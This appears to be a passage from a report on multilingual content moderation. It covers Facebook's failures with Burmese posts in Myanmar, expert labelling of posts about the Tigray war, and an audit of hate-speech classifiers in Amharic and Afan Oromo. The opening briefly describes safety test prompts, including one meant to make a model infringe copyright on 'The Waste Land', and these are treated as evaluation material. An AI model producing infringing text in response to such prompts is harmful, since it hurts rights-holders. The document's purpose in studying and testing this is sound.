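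The criteria for intellectual property depended on national law. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada would. One prompt designed to make the model infringe copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless there. In Britain his work is protected until the end of 2035.

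Vij and colleagues conclude that prompts need to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally. They also advise testers to try the judge's instructions in several languages, but they report no such comparison. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines the network's joint exercises, found no exercise published after the July 2025 one on AI agents, so the network has probably not published a follow-up.

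### Translating by team and testing the result

Survey researchers have long worked on this problem, because a question that changes its meaning in translation ruins a comparison between countries. The European Social Survey, which runs in dozens of countries, uses a procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work separately, then go over their versions with a reviewer who knows how questionnaires work. An adjudicator settles any disagreements. Before the survey begins, the team tries the questions on a small group, often asking people to explain in their own words what a question means. The team also records its decisions so that later teams can see why it chose a word.

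A single pretest of Facebook's Arabic policy would very likely have caught the "phone calls" error. Internews suspected that the companies had used machine translation with little human checking, because the Amharic version repeatedly mixed up singular and plural.

Annotation projects usually do part of what survey researchers do. In the institutes' exercise, native speakers checked the translated prompts. Magdy and colleagues translated their 24 rules and tested the annotators on posts with obvious answers. Such a test identifies annotators who are careless or can't follow the rules at all, but it doesn't show whether the annotators and the company understand an ambiguous phrase such as "terrorist activity" in the same way.

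Zhang and colleagues came closer to a real pretest in ALTO, their Arabic, French and Swahili dataset on online violence against women. They took their definitions partly from United Nations agencies, then treated the first two batches, a little under 200 posts per language on average, as a trial. After each batch, they met the local annotators to discuss disagreements. These discussions led to the rule that slurs for women aimed at men do not count as violence against women unless the use is so extreme that it would probably distress women who read it.

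The categories still fitted the three languages unevenly. "Damning", which came from earlier research on Arabic, applied to 20 Arabic posts, one French post and no Swahili posts. Doxxing, publishing or threatening to publish someone's private details, applied to 87 Swahili posts and none in the other languages, though this may reflect how the researchers found the posts. The agreement scores are for the finished collection, so they don't measure how much the meetings improved the labels.

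### One rulebook or many

Whether everyone should have the same rules is a separate question from how well those rules are translated. Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply one set of policies worldwide. Company representatives told them that this treats people who post about the same event equally wherever they live, that moderators need to learn only one policy, and that staff can correct a mistake in one place. They also said that a single rulebook lets a company tell a government that no country can change it.

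That last reason is the strongest, because local rules can easily protect the powerful. The Indian platform in CDT's study did not allow Tamil users to criticise Periyar, a celebrated campaigner against caste, although users of its other languages could. Its policy lead did not think anyone had ever written the rule down. In countries where most people disapprove of homosexuality or women's rights campaigns, rules that follow local norms would silence people who challenge those norms. Local rules also lead to errors. Moderators who had to apply different standards by region, as at TikTok, told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which standard applied where.

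How far a single rulebook keeps governments out of content moderation is unknown. Elswah and colleagues leave the question open, and the companies already make temporary exceptions for elections and crises. The claim that a single rulebook treats users equally is weaker still. A Quechua content creator told Thakur that platforms filter abusive words in Spanish and English but leave the same abuse up in Quechua, so the same written policy protects users unequally. Shahid and colleagues cite scholars who accuse the companies of passing off Western values as global standards.

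JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform for Kiswahili speakers, follows each country's norms and laws and assigns moderators to content from their own country. Elswah and colleagues found it promising, but it has only three million users. It would also be in a weak position if a national law silenced critics of the government.

The two sides are partly arguing about different parts of the guidelines. The reasons for uniformity apply mostly to the rule itself, such as a ban on attacking people for the group they were born into. Most of the failures in Quechua, Tamil and Arabic concerned the words, groups and examples that show moderators how to apply the rule. A company could keep the rule the same everywhere and let local speakers supply the rest. One online forum with a Tamil version works somewhat like this. Its moderators take "gray areas" in the translated policies to the policy staff, who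 can then change them, whereas the Quechua moderators had little power to change anything.

Governments could still pressure whoever writes the local lists, for instance to ban a mocking nickname for a president as a slur. Some disputes are also about the rule itself. Moderators in the Maghreb had to approve images that an American platform allowed but that were immodest by local custom, and a better translation would not have resolved that conflict.

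## Facebook's moderation of Burmese posts, 2014 to the present

Facebook's rules already banned the worst posts in Myanmar, so the dispute was mostly about who applied the rules and whether they could read the posts. Myanmar is a largely Buddhist country, and the Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in its western state of Rakhine. For years before August 2017, people posted in Burmese on Facebook that Muslims were dogs or maggots and should be killed. After Rohingya militants attacked police stations that month, the army carried out a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove some 700,000 Rohingya abroad.

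Much of what is known about Facebook's moderation of Burmese posts comes from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Reuters interviewed more than half a dozen former reviewers of Southeast Asian content and read messages from a private group in which Facebook staff and activists discussed Myanmar.

### Who read the Burmese posts

In 2012 only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The next year the government opened the phone market to foreign companies. SIM cards fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook was slow to find people who could read what its new users wrote:

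| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1, in Dublin | not reported | |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not reported | |
| Later in 2015 | about 4, in Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60, mostly in Kuala Lumpur | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | 202,000 |

The last row comes from *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, by Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon. Victoire Rio, who led a network of technology activists in Myanmar, told them that Facebook averaged one reviewer for every 115,000 users worldwide. At that rate, Myanmar would have had about 174 reviewers.

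Before 2015, most of the people reviewing Burmese content worked in English. Some of them were in Manila, where the outsourcing firm Accenture ran a moderation project for Facebook. One former worker there said that when the team couldn't read a possible hate-speech post, they answered "I don't know the language" and left it to Facebook. Facebook had only one or two Burmese speakers, so it could hardly handle these posts itself. When Myanmar's government began reporting false news to the company in 2014, the consultant who had arranged the contact found that the posts had to be translated into English first.

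By 2016 Accenture had moved the project to Kuala Lumpur, where it could recruit Burmese speakers more easily. Former reviewers told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, though Facebook said it set no quota. They also said they were trained to err on the side of leaving posts up. A reviewer who followed that training would leave up a post they had misunderstood.

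Judging some posts required knowledge of the country as well as the language. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, showed Facebook staff a doctored picture of the country's best-known politician, Aung San Suu Kyi, in a Muslim headscarf. Madden explained that people in Myanmar would take the picture to mean that she sympathised with Muslims, a damaging accusation there that an outsider would miss.

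By August 2018, Reuters and human rights researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still on Facebook. Some had been there for six years. Facebook removed the items that Reuters sent it and said that all of them had violated its policies. Since Facebook agreed that these items broke its rules, different norms can't explain why they had stayed up. But the collection doesn't show what share of hateful posts Facebook missed, because the researchers were looking for posts that had survived. Nor does it show that reviewers misjudged the posts, since many may never have reached a reviewer.

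### Why posts did not reach a reviewer

Reviewers worked through a queue of posts, most of which users had reported, rather than searching for hate speech themselves. Reporting was difficult. The tool was at first in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak, and it had several steps that were easy to get wrong. One activist reported a post with a photograph of an aid worker and, above it, a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook answered that the photograph broke no rule. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photograph but not the comment.

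The Intercept (2018) reported that Facebook dismissed United Nations investigators five times over calls to murder a human rights worker. The investigators reported the post four times through the standard tool, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the company's rules. Facebook removed the post weeks later, after the investigators turned to a personal contact at the company.

Facebook came to depend on a few well-connected volunteers. In April 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's systems had detected inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised.

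Software could have found posts that nobody reported, but it had difficulty processing posts from Myanmar because of how their text was encoded. Computers store text as numbers called code points. Most of the world uses Unicode, a standard that assigns a character to each number. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigns different characters to many of the same numbers, so a post typed in one system looks garbled in the other.

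Zawgyi also allows the same visible word to be stored in more than one way. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* compares this to a system in which CAT and CTA look the same to the reader. A filter that searches for one sequence will miss the other, and a classifier has to learn each version of a slur separately from a limited number of examples.

According to *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), over 90% of phones used Zawgyi. Their owners couldn't properly read Facebook help pages written in Unicode, which also made it harder to report posts. In about 2018, Facebook began using a model to estimate whether each text was in Zawgyi or Unicode, then converted everything to Unicode before running its classifiers. The estimate is less reliable for short comments. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019) describes the national switch to Unicode that followed.

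Machine translation could not replace reviewers who read Burmese. Reuters found an August 2017 post that urged people to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) in Myanmar. Facebook's tool translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English-speaking reviewer who relied on that translation would have had no reason to remove the post. But Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, and Reuters did not show that reviewers had relied on the tool. The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018) records that the company withdrew the feature within weeks of the Reuters report.

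### The slur "kalar"

"Kalar" traditionally meant a person of Indian origin. Nationalists increasingly used it to insult Muslims, and the Rohingya in particular. In 2012 one group called its Facebook page the "Kalar Beheading Gang". People also use the word for anyone who looks South Asian. Myanmar Mix, an online magazine, interviewed a young man from Yangon who had been called "kalar" although his mother was Buddhist and his father Sikh.

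In May 2017 Facebook appeared to ban the word. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* reported that dozens of users had been temporarily barred after posting it, some of them for other words containing the same sound. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists several words that contain the same characters:

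| Burmese, in Latin letters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| kalar htaing | chair |
| kalar pae | split pea |
| kalar oat | camel |
| kalarkaar | curtain |

Even the question "ku la", meaning roughly "does it cure?", looks like the slur. To test whether Facebook would remove the post, one user wrote that he wanted to sit on a chair, eat split pea curry and watch an Indian film, and Facebook removed it.

An English filter can avoid some of these mistakes by looking for a slur with a space on either side. Burmese generally has no spaces between words, so software must first work out where each word begins and ends. One user suggested checking the neighbouring characters, which would have spared posts that mentioned chairs or split peas. That check would not have helped the writer Aung Kaung Myat, who posted to tell his friends that Facebook had banned the word. Facebook removed his post and barred him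 from posting for 24 hours, although he had used the word to discuss the ban and not to insult anyone.

The users assumed that a filter was to blame. That is plausible, since someone who reads Burmese would hardly confuse the word for "chair" with a slur. But a reviewer who couldn't read Burmese and only looked for the banned characters could have made the same mistake.

Writing for Facebook in *Hard Questions* in June, Allan (2017) said the policy was to remove "kalar" when someone used it to attack a person or group and to leave harmless uses alone. He said the company had struggled to enforce this but had since got it right. He did not make clear whether Facebook had changed the rule or only its enforcement. *Who Owns a Word?*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that Facebook still often took down posts containing the word regardless of context.

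Facebook had removed jokes about furniture that contained the word "kalar", but it also failed to remove real attacks that used the word. In September 2017, a few months after Allan's explanation, someone called Rohingya "non-human kalar dogs" and wrote that their race had to be destroyed. Reuters found the post still online the following August.

The rule Allan described is better than a ban on the word but harder to apply. Software can enforce a ban by matching characters, if it handles the fonts correctly. Deciding whether "kalar" is an attack takes someone who understands the whole post, and Facebook had few such people. The mistakes also hurt the volunteers Facebook depended on. According to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*, angry users blamed the policy on members of the local technology community who had been helping the company find dangerous posts.

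### What Facebook admitted and changed

Activists and researchers had warned Facebook about Myanmar since at least 2013. In August 2018 Su, a Facebook product manager, wrote that the company had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate". Facebook also commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees.

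Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were largely adequate but badly enforced. They wanted Burmese staff who knew the country's politics, religions and conflicts, and asked that reviewers see the whole comment thread instead of a single comment. Some local groups complained that Facebook had in effect outsourced the work to them.

Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not audit whether the company's policies worked in practice. When Facebook published the assessment, Warofka (2018) acknowledged in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that the company had not been "doing enough" before 2018. News outlets reported this as a confession. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the assessment anodyne and argues that it gives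 a different picture.

Warofka also offered figures as evidence of progress. Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. It found 63% of these before anyone reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it doesn't measure how many hateful posts the company missed. It can also rise when users report less. If software finds 40 hateful posts and users report another 60, the company's share is 40%. If users report only 20, its share rises to 67% although its software is no better.

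Facebook still made mistakes after adding more Burmese-speaking reviewers. Rio saw more moderation errors in the third quarter of 2018, which may partly reflect more aggressive enforcement. She pointed out that reviewers in Ireland needed permission to work there, so most came from the diaspora, and many had not lived in Myanmar since the internet became common. They could read Burmese but might not know newer slang or recent quarrels. Facebook's coverage of the country's more than 100 other languages was also in doubt.

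In October 2018 the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency posted photographs of a rally addressed by Wirathu, a monk known for his anti-Muslim speeches. Facebook had banned Wirathu and any praise or support for him. It treated the agency's news about him as support and took down its page for nearly ten hours. The agency's founder blamed software, while Facebook said that people look at reported content.

Burmese reviewers may also share the prejudices they are supposed to police. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar was struck by how normal dehumanising language had become in the country. A Burmese reviewer could understand an attack on the Rohingya and still think it acceptable. BSR's interviewees asked for a diverse team partly for this reason, though BSR gives no example of a biased decision. Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. Four reviewers all found that a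 Burmese post about China broke the rules, but the Oversight Board later overturned its removal.

Within about a year, Facebook hired dozens of reviewers, improved its software, began converting Zawgyi text and banned prominent extremists and army leaders, so the case can't show which of these reforms helped most. Myanmar also attracted attention because things went so badly there, which makes it a poor guide to how often similar staffing would fail elsewhere, though Ethiopia offers a second case for comparison. The history is better evidence of how moderation can fail. One reviewer's account of being unable to read posts shows that the problem existed, but not how many decisions it affected.

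### Whether the posts led to violence

Facebook's failure to remove hateful posts is well documented, but how far those posts caused violence is disputed. In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, as TIME reported. The mission was more cautious in its report later that year, calling Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate and its response "slow and ineffective", although improved in recent months. The mission wrote that the extent to which posts had led to discrimination and violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". It regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech for the country.

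BSR warned against overestimating Facebook's link to human rights violations, because this could divert attention from the government and army. Facebook had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there is evidence for it. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, clashes in Rakhine killed scores of people and displaced 140,000, so violence on that scale could evidently happen without Facebook. But the attacks of 2017 were far larger, so the earlier clashes do not show that Facebook made no difference.

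The army's own use of Facebook makes it harder to tell whether posts there led to attacks on the Rohingya. UN investigators examined posts on 43 pages from July to December 2017 and found a coordinated campaign by the military to dehumanise the Rohingya (Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, 2024). The army was spreading hatred while its soldiers attacked villages, so posts and attacks would have increased together even if soldiers had acted only on orders and never looked at Facebook.

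Facebook posts may have influenced civilians more than soldiers. The UN mission found that Rakhine men in some villages had joined the army's operations, mostly to loot and burn. In 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere before riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The Mandalay case is closer to direct evidence that posts led to violence, though the rumour might have been enough to start a riot without Facebook.

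### A test of Facebook's moderation in 2025 and 2026

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tested how Facebook now handles hate speech in the country. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group collected 232 public Facebook posts that it judged to be "actionable" hate speech, meaning that international human rights law would permit or require restricting them. It judged each post by its political context, the speaker's influence and intent, and the post's content, reach and likelihood of leading to harm. More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya.

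The group watched each post for a month, used ordinary accounts in Myanmar to report those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 132 | 100 |
| After 100 reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals against 89 rejections | 13 | 84 |

About 57% of the posts disappeared before the group acted, and 36% were still up at the end. The 57% may overstate Facebook's performance, because some authors may have deleted their own posts. The reports' very low success rate doesn't apply to reports in general, because the group reported only posts that had already stayed up for a month. Those were probably the posts that were hardest for Facebook's systems or reviewers to recognise, or that Facebook had already decided to allow.

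The sample also left out the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately for safety reasons. Only about 1% of the remaining posts openly encouraged imminent physical harm. Three quarters used slurs or mocked people's identity, and 61% portrayed a whole group as criminals or a threat. The test treated Human Rights Myanmar's judgements as correct, though another Burmese reader might disagree with some of them. It included no harmless posts, so it can't show whether Facebook still removes innocent uses of words such as "kalar".

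The timing of the rejections suggests that nobody may have read some of the reports. Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after Human Rights Myanmar submitted them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Accepted reports showed no such pattern. The group suspects that reports expired automatically at a deadline, but acknowledges that Facebook might process them in batches.

A change in policy may explain some of the surviving posts. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would focus its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, to reduce mistaken removals. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the same period of 2025. The share that Facebook found without a user report fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. The company again depends more on user reports, although in this test they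 rarely got a post removed.

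## Moderation of the Tigray war from Nairobi and an expert labelling study

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that had governed the northern region of Tigray since 1991, according to the conflict monitor ACLED (2024). *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of AI, gives a death toll of 600,000 to 800,000 and more than 100,000 victims of rape.

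From 2019, the outsourcing firm Sama reviewed Ethiopian Facebook posts, including those about the war, in Nairobi, with few speakers of Ethiopia's estimated 100 languages. A former moderator writes in a report for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024) that Sama recruited her in March 2021, four months into the war, and that 260 moderators lost their jobs after Meta ended the contract in January 2023.

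Ethiopia, like Myanmar, had too few reviewers who could read the posts. The war also divided the people who could read them, so a reviewer might well belong to a group that a post attacked or defended.

### What leaked documents showed about languages

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal company documents. They showed that Facebook's "integrity systems" supported only two of Ethiopia's languages, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) describes the same gap, saying that Facebook had hate-speech classifiers for only two of the country's six most-spoken languages. Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia.

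The two languages are the ones the software covered, and the reviewers in Nairobi may have read others. But without a classifier to find posts in the other languages, the reviewers would have had to wait for users to report them. Chala points out that the gap is also hard to notice in company statistics, because a classifier flags nothing both when it can't process a language and when it finds no hate speech.

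Meta has said it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local knowledge. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) contrasts this with complaints from Ethiopian partners that the company was complacent about the posts they reported. One partner recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also argues that Facebook preferred measures short of removal to protect its user interaction figures. If so, some posts stayed up for commercial reasons that better reviewers would not have changed.

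### Seven experts and 340 posts

In *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and colleagues from DAIR and several universities studied what a moderator needs to know to judge posts about the war. They used keywords to collect 5.5 million posts from Twitter (now X), and seven experts labelled 340 of them over four months. The experts were activists, journalists and a former content moderator, and they worked in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English.

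The researchers based their guidelines on X's rules against hateful conduct, harassment, violent speech and the glorification of violence. Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* that the experts reviewed 55 random posts at a time, to limit their distress and keep the work to an hour a week. They then met to discuss the posts they had disagreed on, recorded the reasons and settled on final labels.

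The study calls some of the posts "genocidal". The New Lines Institute (2024), a think tank, found "at least a reasonable basis to believe" that genocide had taken place, and said a full criminal investigation was needed.

The experts disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after five rounds of discussion. They settled on a final label for each disputed post after discussing it, so the 40% is probably their rate of disagreement on new posts by the end, not the share they could never resolve. That would mean they applied what they had learned from each other to posts they had not yet discussed. If each figure comes from a single batch of 55 posts, the drop is more than three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance, though the later posts may have been easier.

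A 71% disagreement rate is less alarming if a single dissenting label counts as disagreement. For example, if seven people label each post and each has an 84% chance of choosing the most common label, they will all agree on only about 30% of posts.

Other groups of insiders disagree about as often. For *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), native Amharic speakers of varied ethnic and religious backgrounds labelled about 8,300 tweets, with five annotators per tweet. All five agreed on 39% of the tweets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) analyses data in which three annotators labelled each Amharic post and four labelled each post in Afan Oromo, the language of Ethiopia's largest ethnic group. Annotators were unanimous on 53% of the posts in each language.

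### Three readings of "Woyane"

Some disagreements came from the word "Woyane", which means different things to different groups. In Tigrinya, it means "revolutionary". Tigrayans also use it in names they choose for themselves, such as Salsay Woyane Tigray, an opposition party (Addis Fortune's *Verbatim*, 2026). Eritreans use the word for the TPLF. During the war the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the TPLF.

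Ali (2026), in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, an essay by the study's lead author, explains that this matters for moderation because political parties may not get the same protection as ethnic groups. Take an invented post, "No Woyane should hold a government job", and a rule that bans calls to exclude ethnic groups but allows attacks on parties:

| What the moderator thinks "Woyane" means | Meaning of the post | Ruling |
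|---|---|---|
| Revolutionaries | People with radical politics should not work for the state | Leave up |
| The TPLF | Members of one party should not work for the state | Leave up |
| Tigrayans | An ethnic group should not work for the state | Remove |

A moderator who is a native speaker of Tigrinya but knows only the first meaning could leave up an attack on her own community. Removing every post with the word would be no better, since it would silence Tigrayans who call themselves Woyane and remove posts that name a legal party. The writer's language and allegiance are useful clues, but even someone who knows all three meanings can't always tell whether a government supporter means the party or the people, and a hostile writer may leave that unclear on purpose.

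The experts learned about the different meanings while discussing why they had given different labels to a post containing the word. So at least one disagreement came from a gap in knowledge, even though the researchers had chosen the group for its expertise.

### What the experts knew and missed

Another post said "Clean the cockroaches" in Amharic. To recognise it as a call for violence against Tigrayans, a reader had to know that the government and its allies regularly called them cockroaches. One expert did not make the connection. That expert had lived through the war in Tigray, where the communications blackout cut off access to the platforms, and so knew less about how people talked about the war online. Another expert, who lived abroad but had spent the war collecting harmful posts, quickly recognised the call for violence.

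Judging other posts required knowledge of events. One used the hashtag "#FakeAxumMassacre", which is in English, so almost any moderator could read it. Survivors had described the massacre, and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated it. The experts labelled the post as denial of a violent event, but a moderator who had never heard of Axum would have had no reason to object to it.

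The researchers also found that journalists were better at spotting misinformation and activists were better at spotting slurs. There were only seven people, so this could easily reflect individual differences, but as in the other examples, nobody knew everything needed to judge the posts.

These cases strongly support hiring moderators who know the dialects, politics and platforms as well as the language. But the disagreement rates suggest that hiring alone has limits. Even after discussion, the experts struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising. They also disagreed with parts of the guidelines, which lacked newer words used to dehumanise particular groups.

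### Discussion against a majority vote

Abdelkadir and colleagues found that in 51% of cases, discussion produced a different label from the one a majority vote would have given. This figure probably covers only the disputed posts, since a vote and a discussion should give the same label when everyone already agrees. If it covered all the posts, discussion would have had to overturn the majority label on at least 72% of the disputed ones.

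Either way, the choice of procedure made a large difference. The study had no independent answer key, so this doesn't show that the majority was wrong half the time. Whether the discussed label is better depends on what happened in the discussion. If one expert explains who "the cockroaches" are, the others can check the explanation and correct their labels, whereas in a vote they would outnumber her. If the dispute is about how insulting a comparison is, there may be nothing to check, and the most confident or persistent person may win. Iyer reports that one annotator sometimes convinced all the others, which could have happened in either kind of dispute.

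Researchers could test whether discussion mostly brings out facts or mostly rewards persuasive people by having two separate groups of experts discuss the same posts. The groups' labels should be more alike if discussion mostly brings out facts.

Discussion is also slow, so a platform could not discuss every post, but it could discuss a sample of disputed ones and pass on what moderators learn. The fall in disagreement suggests that this would help with later posts too.

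### Hiring and disputes at an outsourcing firm

The researchers also interviewed 15 content moderators who worked on African markets, including Ethiopia. All had worked for a large social media platform through an outsourcing firm, which the study calls OutModeration to protect the moderators.

They said that the firm wanted people who spoke the relevant languages, but that staff shortages often left them judging content in languages or dialects they did not know. The firm tested applicants' cultural knowledge by asking about prominent people and political events. Ali gives the example "Are you familiar with current affairs in the Oromo region?" Applicants could look up most of the answers, and a good score would not show whether they knew what "cockroaches" meant in a wartime post.

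When moderators disagreed, OutModeration took a majority vote. According to the study, the "larger ethnic or gender group consistently wins", whether or not it is right. Tigray has about 6% of Ethiopia's population. If a firm drew five reviewers at random from the whole country, 73% of panels would have no Tigrayan, and only about one in 500 would have a Tigrayan majority. Even if a third of the firm's reviewers were Tigrayan, they would be a majority on just 21% of panels.

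This can cause errors even if the larger group isn't prejudiced, as long as it knows less about insults aimed at the smaller group. Adding voters then makes the majority less accurate. But real panels are not random samples of the country, and people from one ethnic group don't all vote alike. A post in Tigrinya would go mostly to Tigrinya speakers, many of them Tigrayan. The risk for Tigrayans is probably greatest with Amharic posts, because many people from larger groups read Amharic. The claim that the larger group "consistently" wins is based on what moderators remembered, not on a count of votes.

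A moderator who lost a vote had little chance of changing the result, because the platform's representatives usually had the final say. Moderators also faced penalties if their accuracy fell below the standard twice in a row. The researchers argue that this discourages people with local knowledge from dissenting. A quality analyst told them that the job is "not about what you know" but about what the policy says.

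The study did not have Kenyans, or Ethiopians with little knowledge of Tigray, label the same 340 posts, so it can't show how many more mistakes they would have made. The "cockroaches" post suggests that they would have missed some of what the experts caught. The researchers could measure the gap by comparing such a group's labels with the ones the experts agreed on. They would also need experts from other sides of the war, since activists who had documented crimes against Tigrayans may have judged borderline posts more severely than other well-informed Ethiopians.

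The posts came from X, so the study doesn't measure how well Sama's moderators moderated Facebook. X did not respond to the findings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*.

### The killing of Meareg Amare and the case against Meta

In October 2021 a Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as a Tigrayan and alleged links to the TPLF. The post went viral. Users called him a "snake" and a threat to the Amhara, one of Ethiopia's largest ethnic groups. Some commenters complained that such posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

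His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing. Some of the posts included photographs of his father and the family's address, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

It is unclear whether the posts stayed up because reviewers misunderstood them, judged that they broke no rule, or never saw them. Amharic readers would have needed little specialist knowledge to see the danger in a man's address beside calls to act against him. The case is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to respond to warnings than of a failure to understand the posts.

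In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court for about $2 billion. Facebook posts had falsely called Fisseha, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, a TPLF agent. The petitioners allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is not registered in Kenya and its terms of service send such disputes to American courts. The High Court rejected this, holding that it had jurisdiction because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case. Basing the review of Ethiopian posts there therefore allowed Ethiopians to sue Meta in Kenya. Sama stopped the review work in March 2023, three months after the filing.

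The High Court also found that the case raised substantial questions about fundamental rights and qualified for a specially appointed bench. But by late August 2026 it had not heard the main claims. At its next hearing, scheduled for 12 November, it was due to consider whether the petitioners could add new evidence over Meta's opposition. The ruling on jurisdiction does not decide whether Facebook contributed to the killing. Gathimba writes that the truce that ended the war has collapsed, so moderators may again have to judge posts about fighting in Tigray.

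### An audit of classifiers in Amharic and Afan Oromo

Chala's September 2026 audit tested whether publicly available software can find the hate speech that moderators miss. It used 838 public posts written on Facebook, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2025, of which 470 were in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo. Two people had labelled each post. About 71% were hateful, and the rest were neutral or counterspeech (posts that challenge hate speech).

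Google's Perspective API rejected every post because it supports neither language, so Chala gave it human translations into English. The second classifier was AfroXLMR, a language model that Chala trained on Amharic posts from AfriHate, a collection of labelled posts in African languages. The third, Amharic mBERT, works only in Amharic.

| Classifier | Language | Hateful posts it caught | Other posts it wrongly flagged |
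|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, on translations | Amharic | 11% | none |
| Perspective, on translations | Afan Oromo | 9% | none |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 64% | 20 of 139 |
| AfroXLMR | Afan Oromo | 17% | about 3 of 102 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 56% | 29 of 139 |

The Perspective figures cover the 82% of translations that it could score. It missed nine in ten hateful posts even though human translators had translated them. One likely reason is that a translation can reproduce the words "clean the cockroaches" without making clear whom they refer to. Another is that Chala masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which probably made the hateful posts harder for all three classifiers to detect.

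Chala concludes that the main problem is missed hate speech rather than wrongly flagged harmless posts. That is true of the test set, but most of its posts were hateful, unlike those on an ordinary feed. If only 100 of 10,000 Amharic posts were hateful and AfroXLMR made mistakes at the same rates as in the audit, it would catch 64 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag about 1,400 others. The number of wrongly flagged posts would probably be lower in practice, because 17 of its 20 false alarms in Amharic were counterspeech, which often repeats hateful language and is much rarer than everyday chat. Still, a platform that let this classifier delete posts automatically could remove more harmless posts than hateful ones.

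The agreement between the audit's two human coders is also suspiciously high. Their kappa was 0.97, while the Tigray experts initially disagreed on 71% of their posts. Chala chose the sample deliberately rather than at random and excluded 113 of the original 951 posts, including those that did not fit a choice between "hate" and "not hate". The test may therefore contain few posts that insiders disagree about, and classifiers would probably do worse on those.

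Chala attributes the poor result for Afan Oromo to a lack of training data and says that AfriHate has none for the language, but elsewhere lists Afan Oromo among the languages in AfriHate. *Beyond Majority Voting* uses 4,926 labelled hate-speech posts in Afan Oromo, so the data exist. The audit shows that a classifier trained on Amharic does not work in Afan Oromo. It did not test a classifier trained on Afan Oromo or the private systems that Facebook, X and TikTok use.

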